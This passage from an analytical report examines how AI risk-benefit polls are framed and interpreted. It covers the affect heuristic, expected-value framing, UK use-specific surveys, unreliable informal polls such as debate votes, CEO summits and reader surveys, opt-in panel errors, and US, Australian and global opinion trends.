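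Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested the idea in 2000, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In one experiment, some participants had to rate technologies and activities quickly while others had as much time as they liked. The negative relationship between risk and benefit ratings was stronger among the rushed participants, as expected if people rely more on feelings when they have less time to think.

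In a second experiment, participants read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each passage described only the benefits or only the risks, as either high or low. Participants tended to change their view of the other attribute too. For example, those who read that a technology's benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risks, even though the passage didn't mention risk.

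These experiments used university students and did not involve AI. The second also has another possible explanation, because the researchers changed what people read and did not change their feelings directly. A reader who learns that nuclear power is very useful might infer that governments would spend heavily on making it safe, which would produce the same result without relying on feelings.

The evidence that the affect heuristic shapes opinion about AI is mixed. The strong correlation in the German study fits it, but part of that correlation could come from the study's design. Each participant rated a random selection of developments, so someone who drew more of the frightening ones would have a higher average for risk and a lower average for benefit, whatever their feelings about AI. Pew's respondents all rated AI as a whole, and their two ratings were almost unrelated. Among Bao's scientists,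 benefit ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in risk ratings. For military AI, perceived risk can even go together with support.

Some people give higher ratings than others on any scale, which raises their ratings of both risk and benefit and could hide a modest negative relationship between the two. Even so, a single feeling of liking or disliking can't be the main source of both judgements in these American surveys. Such a feeling may matter more when people judge one specific development than when they judge AI in general, where the risks and benefits they think of are often about different things. An experiment that gave people new information about AI's benefits and then measured their view of its risks would be a better test than any of these correlations.

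### What "outweigh" can mean

Even a person with precise views about both risks and benefits may not have an obvious answer to a net-benefit question. Suppose a voter believes there is a 90% chance that AI turns out well, which she values at +10, and a 10% chance of a disaster, which she values at −100. One way to combine these is to calculate the expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its chance and adds the results:

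(0.90 × 10) + (0.10 × −100) = −1.

By this calculation the risks outweigh the benefits, although she thinks a good outcome is nine times as likely as a bad one. Now suppose she lowers the chance of disaster to 5%:

(0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × −100) = +4.5.

Now the benefits outweigh the risks. Her verdict changes when the expected value is zero, at a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of disaster. If she valued the disaster at −1,000, her verdict would change at about 1%. Few people could say confidently whether they put the chance of a disaster at 8% or 10%, yet in the first example that difference decides the answer. Two people with nearly identical beliefs can therefore give opposite answers to a poll. AI researchers can also be optimistic overall and see some chance of catastrophe without contradicting themselves.

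People can reasonably weigh a gamble without using expected value. Some won't accept even a small chance of ruin, and would say the risks outweigh the benefits if that chance were 5% or 1%. Others ignore small chances and would favour the benefits at 10%. Many of AI's harms and benefits can also happen together. If AI puts translators out of work and speeds up cancer diagnosis, there are no alternative outcomes to average, so a person has to decide how much the translators' loss should count against the patients' gain.

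The surveys described above don't show whether people's verdicts on AI rest on the chance of harm or on its size. Bao's participants rated how likely the outcomes were, but not how good or bad they would be, so someone in the "high risk" group might expect harms that are likely but mild. When Brauner and colleagues measured value, they asked people to assume that each development had already come true, so those ratings left out its likelihood. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both likelihood and size, and then ask for their verdict.

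### AI in general and its particular uses

British polls show a similar difference between how people judge AI in general and how they judge particular uses. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that people in the UK are more likely to see AI as a risk than as an opportunity in a range of areas. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that people are more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits, such as assessing the risk of cancer.

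The most detailed evidence comes from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK adults from a randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024. Participants rated how beneficial and how concerning they found each of eight uses of AI. Each person's net score for a use is their benefit rating minus their concern rating, and can range from −3 to +3. The table shows the published figures for seven of the uses.

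| Use of AI | Beneficial | Concerning | Average net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 86% | – | +1.34 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | +1.17 |
| General-purpose chatbots and similar tools | 63% | 47% | +0.38 |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | −0.07 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% | Below 0 |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | −0.56 |
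| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | Below 0 |

The eighth use, assessing whether someone will repay a loan, had a positive score. Since 91% considered facial recognition in policing beneficial and 39% were concerned about it, at least 30% must have held both views. The same calculation gives at least 20% for driverless cars. People can therefore consider a single use of AI beneficial and still be concerned about it, just as they can with AI in general.

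Opinions also vary within one field. Cancer scans and mental health chatbots are both uses of AI in health care, but they are near opposite ends of the table. In American surveys described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *Study Finds Most People Trust Doctors More than AI* (2025), most people were reluctant to let ChatGPT and similar tools diagnose their condition but saw promise in AI that helps to diagnose cancer. A single question about "AI in health care" would combine opinions about these different uses.

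Net scores close to zero are hard to interpret. Subtracting one rating from the other gives concern and benefit equal weight, but people may not. In the German study, the public gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. The score of −0.07 for robotic care assistants therefore doesn't show that people would reject them if asked for a single verdict. The scores for cancer scans and mental health chatbots are far enough from zero to be more informative.

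For the first survey, *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute questioned 4,010 adults in Great Britain in late 2022 about 17 uses of AI. The researchers asked about specific uses partly because many people find "AI" hard to define. They cite a 2022 government survey in which only 13% said they could give a full explanation of the term. Perceived benefit outweighed concern for ten uses, and was balanced with it for two. Concern was greater for the other five: autonomous weapons, driverless cars, software that screens job applicants, and two kinds of targeted online advertising, for products and for political parties.

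Net scores fell between the two surveys because people became more concerned about all six uses that appeared in both, while seeing about as much benefit in them as before. The share concerned about AI in welfare decisions, for example, rose from 44% to 59%. A net-benefit question would have shown that opinion had worsened, but not that people still valued these uses about as much as they had two years earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats the comparison as indicative only, because the make-up of the sample changed and the second survey added Northern Ireland.

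In Britain, people on the political left and right also differ more in their concern about AI than in how beneficial they think it is. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in a chapter of *British Social Attitudes*, divided the 2024 respondents by political outlook. They found that 36% of people on the left and 35% on the right saw mental health chatbots as beneficial, while 68% on the left and 59% on the right were concerned about them. In Bao's study, by contrast, scientists and the public agreed about the harms but disagreed about the benefits. Reassurance about safety might therefore narrow the British political gap, but it would probably do little to narrow the gap between scientists and the public.

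The number of uses with a positive score depends on which uses the researchers chose, so it can't be read as a verdict on AI as a whole. The 2022 list included robotic vacuum cleaners and climate simulations, which people liked, and autonomous weapons, which they didn't. The 2024 list left out all three. There is also no reason to think that people asked about "AI" average their views across such a list. When the Office for National Statistics asked British adults for a single verdict in 2023, more said that the risks were greater than said that the benefits were, although most of the uses in the survey a few months earlier had positive scores.

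## What informal polls can and cannot show

Many figures about opinion on AI come from informal polls, which have no designed sample. A speaker asks an audience to raise their hands, a debate organiser takes a vote before and after the speeches, or a business school questions the executives at its summit. Newspapers poll their readers, and anyone can post a question on social media for whoever sees it. Such polls are quick and cheap, and they sometimes reach people whom pollsters rarely do, such as the heads of large companies. But nobody knows how the people who voted differ from those who didn't, and organisers often leave out the exact question or the number of votes.

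### Votes before and after a debate

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, asked its audience to vote on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 33% opposed it. About 92% said they were willing to change their minds. After the debate, support was 64%. The Munk Debates page *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for the opponents.

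The second count was much less reliable than the first. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked the audience to vote by email. They first gave the result as 61% to 39% and later corrected it to 64% to 36%. Von Wendt notes that nobody knows how many people replied. If 40% of the motion's opponents and 35% of its supporters had replied, the count would have shown 64% support even if nobody had changed their mind.

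Even a perfect count wouldn't have shown that the opponents argued better, because they had more people to win over. Suppose each side had persuaded 10% of the people who started on the other side. The supporters would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving them with 63.6%, which rounds to the official result. The rules also give partisans a reason to misreport their first vote, since the side that gains votes wins. A supporter can help their side by voting against the motion at the start and for it at the end.

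The motion was not a net-benefit question either, since someone could support it and still expect AI's benefits to outweigh its risks.

### Polls of guests and readers

In the same month, a leadership institute run by the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld polled 119 chief executives at its virtual CEO summit, which Fortune (2023) describes as invitation-only. Matt Egan reported for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 8% thought AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% in ten years. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

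The 42% in the headline represents 50 people. The reported answers add up to 100% and include nothing between ten years and never, so an executive who expected the danger to come in 2050 apparently had no suitable answer. The word "could" also covers someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand.

In a separate question, 58% of the executives said that the potential catastrophe from AI is not overstated. Since 58% had said that AI could never destroy humanity, at least 16% must have given both answers, perhaps because they had a smaller catastrophe in mind. 87% said that AI's opportunities are not overstated, so at least 29% thought both that AI could destroy humanity and that its promise isn't exaggerated. Readers who saw only one of these two results would not learn of this ambivalence.

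The poll can't show what share of all chief executives hold these views, because the institute chose whom to invite and the guests chose whether to come. It does show that dozens of chief executives were willing to say AI could destroy humanity. The participants included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, so the worry was not confined to campaigners and AI researchers. That conclusion doesn't require a random sample, but it does assume that respondents gave their true identities and meant their answers.

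Reader polls are open to more people, and the organisers know less about who answers. The Epoch Times, a conservative American newspaper, surveyed its readers by email and social media on May 6 and 7, 2026, and received 1,063 responses. Pointer (2026), in *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most readers believe AI's risk outweighs its reward, but gives neither the percentage nor the wording of the question. The published figures concern narrower statements:

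- 88% agreed that AI development is advancing faster than our ability to control it.
- 79% agreed that AI systems will at some point act in ways that conflict with human interests.
- 77% agreed that widespread use of AI is likely to replace jobs and create economic insecurity.

Most of the statements were critical of AI, so readers who tend to agree with any statement would have raised these figures. But one statement, about whether humans will be able to keep control of increasingly advanced AI, seems to have been favourable. Only about 11% believed humans will, while 69% disagreed, which suggests that agreement bias wasn't the main reason for the result.

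The newspaper's readers may not be far from national opinion. In Quinnipiac's random telephone poll in March, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In a September Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the questions differ too much for a proper comparison, and only the random samples are evidence of national opinion, because the reader poll covers only the readers who chose to answer it.

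Polls on social media have the same weakness, and their audience can also change while voting is open. If a well-known critic of AI reposts the question, many of the critic's followers may vote within a few hours. The result then depends on who shared the poll and when.

### Shows of hands

People voting by a show of hands can see how others vote. The psychologist Solomon Asch studied the pressure to conform in the 1950s by asking people to say aloud which of several lines matched another in length. When everyone before them gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it in about a third of cases. They did so less often when they could write their answers privately. Questions about AI's risks and benefits have no visibly right answer, so the pressure could be greater. A junior officer may also hesitate to raise a hand in front of a commander, or an official to openly contradict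 a minister.

When speakers poll an audience, they can reduce the influence of other people's votes by asking everyone to close their eyes or vote on their phones. They also need to ask about every answer, including "about equal" and "don't know". If a speaker asks only who thinks the risks are greater, the people who keep their hands down could be optimistic, undecided or not listening.

The Munk Debate votes hint at how much the polling method might matter. Von Wendt counted the hands raised by people visible behind the stage and found almost a tie, whereas the email vote was nearly two to one. Social pressure may explain the gap, but the people behind the stage may also have differed from the rest of the audience, as may those who answered the email.

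Often nobody counts the hands raised in an informal poll. At an event that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published as *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, the presider asked who in the room worked on AI and described the response as "a healthy smattering". This was a sensible question to start with, because a vote on AI's risks is hard to interpret without knowing who voted. But an estimate that vague can't be used to compare one audience with another.

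Figures from a show of hands can also lose their context when people repeat them. Von Wendt originally listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of the probability of an existential risk from AI. A commenter under the article, apparently Bengio, explained that the range referred to the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety. The commenter didn't say how many people voted.

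Some accounts of an audience's opinion don't involve a vote. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) quotes the campaign group Human Rights Watch on the "tremendous discomfort" it had met when discussing autonomous weapons with military and government officials, scientists and the public. In *AI Safety*, a later report for the US Navy, Lewis (2019) writes that the public reacted badly to a Navy official's assurance about autonomous weapons, and gives one tweet as an example. Both impressions may be correct, but people who talk to a campaign group know what it stands for, and a tweet that stands out to an author is unlikely to be typical.

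### Why a larger room doesn't cure a skewed one

People often defend an informal poll by pointing to the number of votes. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula that shows why this is a poor defence:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation.

The error is the difference between the poll's result and the true figure for the population. The correlation is between holding an opinion and taking part in the poll, f is the share of the population that answered, and the standard deviation measures how much opinions vary. If the population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 0.5.

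Suppose that 100 people answer out of a population of 1,000,000, so f is 0.0001, and that the correlation is 0.005. The error is then

0.005 × √(0.9999 / 0.0001) × 0.5 = 0.25,

or 25 percentage points. The poll finds 75% on one side when the truth is 50%.

Even a correlation of 0.005 matters when so few people take part. In this example, 75 of the 500,000 people on one side answered and 25 of the 500,000 on the other, so people on the first side were three times as likely to answer. That difference is easy to imagine at a conference on AI safety or a trade fair for AI companies. The 100 answers are about as accurate as a random sample of four people.

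If the organisers fill a hall of 1,000 people in the same way, and one side is still three times as likely to come, the vote will be 750 to 250 and the error will still be 25 points. A larger share of the population takes part, which on its own would reduce the error, but the correlation rises to about 0.016 and cancels the gain. The margin of error that a journalist might calculate from the usual formula falls from 9.8 points to 3.1, so the larger poll looks more precise even though it is just as wrong.

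A larger audience reduces the error if the correlation stays the same, but less than one might hope. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.005, the error would be 7.9 points. Meng estimated a correlation of about that size in surveys before the 2016 American election, where Donald Trump's supporters were less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

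Nobody can use the formula to correct an informal poll, because calculating the correlation requires knowing the opinions of people who didn't answer. An organiser can reduce the problem by recruiting people in a way unrelated to their views, as random sampling does.

### Evidence from opt-in panels

Researchers have studied opt-in online panels much more closely than shows of hands or reader polls. Their findings cast doubt on the panels' accuracy, even though pollsters usually weight the panels to resemble the population. The two polls on Holocaust denial that Roser cites are a good test because they used the same question. The opt-in result was 17 points higher than the other.

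Insincere answers can cause errors like this. In another Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Members of paid panels have a reason to click through a survey without reading it, and some lie about their age or background to qualify for more surveys.

This kind of error is much larger for rare opinions than for common ones. Suppose the true figure for Holocaust denial is 3%, but about 36% of respondents to an opt-in poll answer at random, agreeing half the time. The poll would find 20%, an error of 17 points. If the same share answered at random when asked about AI, and 37% of the population were positive, the poll would find 42%, an error of 5 points. Random answers also pull a forced choice towards an even split, so they could make a country look more divided about AI than it is.

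People who answer a newspaper's poll or attend a debate usually aren't paid, so they have less reason to answer carelessly. But they are probably more likely to have strong feelings about the subject. If so, the error comes from who takes part, as in Meng's formula, and can push the result far from the middle.

### Changes of mind within a room

An informal poll can be good evidence about the people who voted in it. For example, it can show whether a talk changed the audience's minds, even if the audience is unusual. For that, the same people have to vote on the same question before and after the talk, in private and with nothing to gain from misreporting their first vote. The organiser also needs to link each person's two votes, because the overall swing doesn't show how many people moved in each direction.

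Among 300 people, a net swing of 3 points against a motion is nine people. If nine switched to opposing it and nobody switched the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation. If switchers were equally likely to go either way, all nine would go in the same direction in only one in 256 debates. But 20 people switching to opposing the motion and 11 switching to supporting it would produce the same swing, and an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The Munk Debates' published result doesn't distinguish between these cases.

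Linked votes would show that the audience changed its mind during the event, but not which argument was responsible, whether the change lasted, or whether other people would react the same way. Still, an ordinary poll doesn't measure that change. Lewis considers opinion polls too changeable to settle what the public conscience requires on autonomous weapons, and sees more value in open debates where people must give reasons and evidence. Votes before and after such a debate would show whether the reasons made any difference.

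### Contrasts between rooms

Two groups can also be compared if they answer the same question. The World Economic Forum tried this with a session on autonomous weapons at its annual meeting in Davos in January 2016. Before the session, the Forum's *What if* invited readers of its website to vote. *Experts on killer robots at Davos*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (which misdates the session to 2015), reports that 88% of people in the room and 55% of those outside would rather have autonomous weapons defend them than human "sons and daughters" if they were attacked.

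The campaign wants a ban on autonomous weapons, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these figures. It doesn't say how many people voted, but even with 20 voters in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 26 points, which is smaller than the 33-point gap. That calculation treats the voters as random samples of the people who might have voted. The two groups probably did differ, but this doesn't establish that business and political leaders are keener on autonomous weapons than the public, because the people outside had also chosen to vote and may not be typical of the public. Some people voted before the session and others during it, so they may also have heard different arguments.

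The 88% is also a poor measure of support for autonomous weapons because the alternative in the question was to send one's own children into danger. The Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) instead compared autonomous weapons with remotely operated ones, which also keep soldiers at a distance, and 71% of respondents preferred their country to use the remotely operated ones. The Davos voters may have wanted to protect soldiers more than they wanted machines to choose targets.

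To compare rooms fairly, a speaker needs to use the same wording, answer options and voting method, and to ask at the same point in the talk. The speaker should also record how many people were present, including those who didn't vote. Suppose 80 of the 100 people at one conference vote, and 64 of them say AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The share for the whole room is between 64% and 84%, depending on what the 20 non-voters think. If 80 of 100 people vote at a second conference and 24 choose the risks, the range is 24% to 44%. The ranges don't overlap, so the two rooms differ in how they answer the question.

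A show of hands in two rooms isn't enough to attribute that difference to the audiences' professions. A military audience and a policy audience may also differ in age, seniority and nationality, and in what the previous speaker told them. Counting more hands in the same two rooms wouldn't separate these explanations. The speaker would need to repeat the question at several events for each profession, and formal surveys of officers and officials would still be better evidence of what people in those professions think.

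## The general public: trends, groups and countries

Pew Research Center has tracked American opinion of AI since 2021, and Gallup since 2023, each repeating its own question with comparable samples. Both have found that Americans under 30 have become much more negative about AI, but their results differ on the trend among all adults.

### Two American trends

Pew's series covers concern and excitement over AI in daily life. The survey dates below come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the age figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The last four columns give the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

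| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

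Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. The changes since then are about the size of the margin of error, which was 1.8 points in 2026.

Pew's different introduction in 2021 can't explain the rise in concern. If its mild description of AI as "computer programs" had held concern down, concern should have jumped when Pew dropped it, but it rose by only one point. The 14-point rise came later, between two surveys with the same wording. Excitement fell slightly between 2021 and 2022, from 18% to 15%, but that change is less certain and could be an effect of the wording.

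According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's measure of concern barely changed over the same three years.

The two results are compatible, because people can decide that AI is doing less harm than they had feared and still feel uneasy about it. In 2026, 52% chose Gallup's middle answer, "equal", and only 9% chose "more good". Most of the movement in Gallup's series must therefore have been between "equal" and "more harm", and someone who switched between those answers may have changed their mind only slightly.

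A third series covers a much shorter period. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over ten years and 42% expected a negative one. In Annenberg's summer survey, the figures were 18% and 39%. Both differences are within the first survey's 3.5-point margin of error, so they are not evidence that opinion changed during the spring.

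### Which changes can be linked to events

The timing of the jump in concern in Pew's surveys suggests that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Pew began its December survey less than two weeks later, when few people had tried the chatbot, and found concern almost unchanged from 2021. By the following August, concern had risen by 14 points. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also describes a sudden shift in attitudes between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, with little change since. Ipsos polls 32 countries, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to American politics.

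The 14-point rise in the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI probably had more to do with what people heard about AI than with bad experiences using ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of American adults said in 2023 that they had ever used ChatGPT. Nearly four in five of those users would have had to become more concerned than excited to account for the whole rise. In the same months, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed public warnings about AI's dangers. Because the two surveys were more than seven months apart, they can't separate the effects of GPT-4, the warnings and the news coverage of both.

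The worsening in Gallup's 2026 survey is harder to explain. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, points out that AI evangelists and company insiders have repeatedly told Americans in recent months that the technology could end all life on Earth. But Gallup interviewed its Bentley sample in early May and Pew its panel in late June, so the warnings that made news in September came too late to affect either survey, though earlier warnings may have had some effect.

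Fear of losing jobs to AI is a more plausible explanation because it rose in the same surveys. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. In Gallup's, the share who expect this over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year. But the direction of cause is uncertain, because people who come to dislike AI for another reason may also start to expect more harm from it, including to jobs.

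If an unexpected event happens during a survey, researchers can better measure its effect by comparing people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. The two groups should be alike in most other respects, provided that the event didn't change who was willing to answer. Annual surveys rarely catch an event in this way, so most explanations of their trends rely on an event and a change in opinion happening at about the same time.

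### The turn among young adults

The trend among adults under 30 is better established than the trend for the whole population, because Pew and Gallup found nearly the same path with different questions and different panels:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

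Young adults' view of AI therefore improved for only one year. By 2025 it was worse than in 2023 on both measures, while Gallup's figure for all adults was still 9 points better than in 2023.

People join the 18-to-29 age group and leave it as they get older, but this explains only part of the rise in concern. Between August 2024 and June 2026, younger people replaced about a sixth of the group. Even if all of them had been more concerned than excited, the share Pew found to be more concerned would have risen from 39% to about 49%. It reached 55%, so many people who were already in the group must have changed their minds.

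By contrast, concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Pew's overall figure has stayed flat since 2023 because these two large changes offset each other.

In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, and the share who expect it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share who expect fewer jobs also rose, from 75% to 84%, yet Pew found concern about AI falling in roughly the same age group. Expecting job losses evidently doesn't make everyone more concerned about AI overall. It may matter more to people who are looking for their first job or have most of their working lives ahead of them.

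Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has also fallen. Gallup found that the share of under-30s with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Whether young people are now the most negative age group depends on the question. In June 2026, people over 65 were still slightly more likely than those under 30 to be more concerned than excited about AI. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked in February about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 48% of people under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. When asked about the impact on themselves, the figures were 37% and 28%. Older people may be uneasy about AI but not expect it to change their own lives much over the next 20 years.

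### Democrats and Republicans

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The Republican share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which left the parties about level. In June 2026, Roser notes, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Only about one in ten in either party were more excited than concerned.

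The change of president in January 2025 is an obvious explanation. Gottfried and colleagues asked about confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively in 2024, under Joe Biden, and again in 2026, under Donald Trump. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. People seem to trust the government more with AI when their own party is in power.

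This can't be the full explanation, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president, and by only 10 points between 2023 and 2026. The parties' trust in companies has also diverged. In 2024, about 60% of each party lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked it. Democrats may have come to associate the AI industry with the Trump administration, or they may have become more suspicious of large companies in general.

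Young Americans lean Democratic, so the shifts in opinion among young people and among Democrats may partly come from the same people. Pollsters would have to publish trends for young Republicans and older Democrats to separate the effects of age and party.

Some other polls show a much wider party gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is more than three times Pew's. One reason may be that YouGov reports independents separately, while Pew counts people who lean towards a party as part of it, and committed partisans tend to disagree more than leaners do. YouGov's figures also count only the strongest answer, and its poll came nearly three months later.

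Democrats and Republicans differ moderately on jobs and regulation. Annenberg found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about AI costing them their job or reducing their hours. Majorities of both parties, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. AI divides the parties less than some other issues do. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on various issues, the gap between the parties was 65 points for AI regulation and 75 or more for the economy, inflation and immigration.

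### Sex, education and use of AI

Women are more likely than men to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries. Older people, people with less education and people who use the internet less often are also more likely to feel this way.

Education relates differently to worry about jobs. *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* (da Costa) describes a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which college graduates used AI the most and worried most about losing work to it. A graduate can be fairly relaxed about AI in daily life and still have good reason to fear for her job, because chatbots do many of the tasks that graduates are paid for.

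People who use AI are more positive about it than those who don't, by 23 percentage points in Annenberg's summer survey. But opinion in the United States hasn't improved as more people have started using AI. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, although Pew changed that question in between. If using AI had caused the gap in Annenberg's survey, a 16-point rise in use would have raised the positive share by almost 4 points. Instead, the share more excited than concerned fell from 11% to 9%.

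Part of the difference between users and non-users therefore probably arises because people who already like AI try it first. Those who take it up later, perhaps because an employer expects them to, may not come to like it more. Alternatively, using AI may improve people's opinion of it a little, but bad news may have outweighed the effect.

Many users find chatbots helpful. Gottfried and colleagues report that 30% of American adults say chatbots help their productivity and 5% say they hurt it. Only 49% use chatbots, which implies that about six in ten users have noticed a benefit. But in the same survey, 63% of adults said AI is advancing too quickly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that in a separate Gallup survey, 68% of Americans who use AI daily said they were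 worried.

### Australia and the rest of the world

The sharpest recent change outside the United States is in Australia. The Lowy Institute asked the same net-benefit question there in 2024 and 2026. The share choosing the risks rose from 52% to 64%, and the share choosing the benefits fell from 45% to 34%, so the net balance went from −7 to −30. With 1,000 people in each poll, chance would rarely change either share by more than about 4 points.

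Unlike the American trend, the Australian trend is similar across age, education and income groups. But there are only two Australian surveys, so it is unclear whether opinion worsened gradually or all at once. When asked to choose between the risks and the benefits, Australians now answer much as Americans do. Among people who took a side, 35% of Australians and 37% of the American voters NBC surveyed chose the benefits.

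Results from multi-country surveys are more mixed, and sometimes seem to contradict each other. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presented Pew's latest results from 37 countries on September 17. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented Gallup's results, also from 37 countries, five days later. Both titles are accurate, but the pollsters asked about different things.

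| Survey | What people answered | Countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–July 2026 | Separate yes/no questions on whether they felt various ways about AI, such as happy, sad or worried | 37 | More positive than negative feeling in 34 |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, make them excited, make them nervous | 32 | Excited and nervous almost equal on average |
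| Pew, spring 2025 | More concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both | 25 | Medians of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both |

A median here is the figure for the middle-ranked country. People around the world look worried in Pew's medians but cheerful in Gallup's count, and the difference in question wording is probably an important reason. Gallup's respondents could say they felt both happy and worried, whereas Pew's had to say which feeling was stronger or choose a middle option. Pew also asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, which may have drawn attention to the pace of change.

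Gallup also found that in 25 of the 37 countries, a majority of adults who are aware of AI say it will improve their daily lives. In 18, a majority expect it to be good for their country (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Americans are likewise more optimistic in polls about AI's effect on themselves than on society.

The global trend is mixed. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but the share who feel nervous about them also rose, to 52%. At least 11% must therefore be in both groups.

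### Problems in comparing countries

*How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes how Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom before launching its survey. An abstract definition of AI, as something that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped them. Most took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT".

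Gallup defined AI through common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and named tools familiar in each country. This makes the question easier to understand, but people in different countries hear different examples. The results are mainly about chatbots and similar tools, so they can't be extended to military AI.

The testers also asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, but participants resisted choosing. One Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant was not worried for herself but was worried about jobs for people early in their careers. Gallup therefore switched to separate yes/no questions about each feeling.

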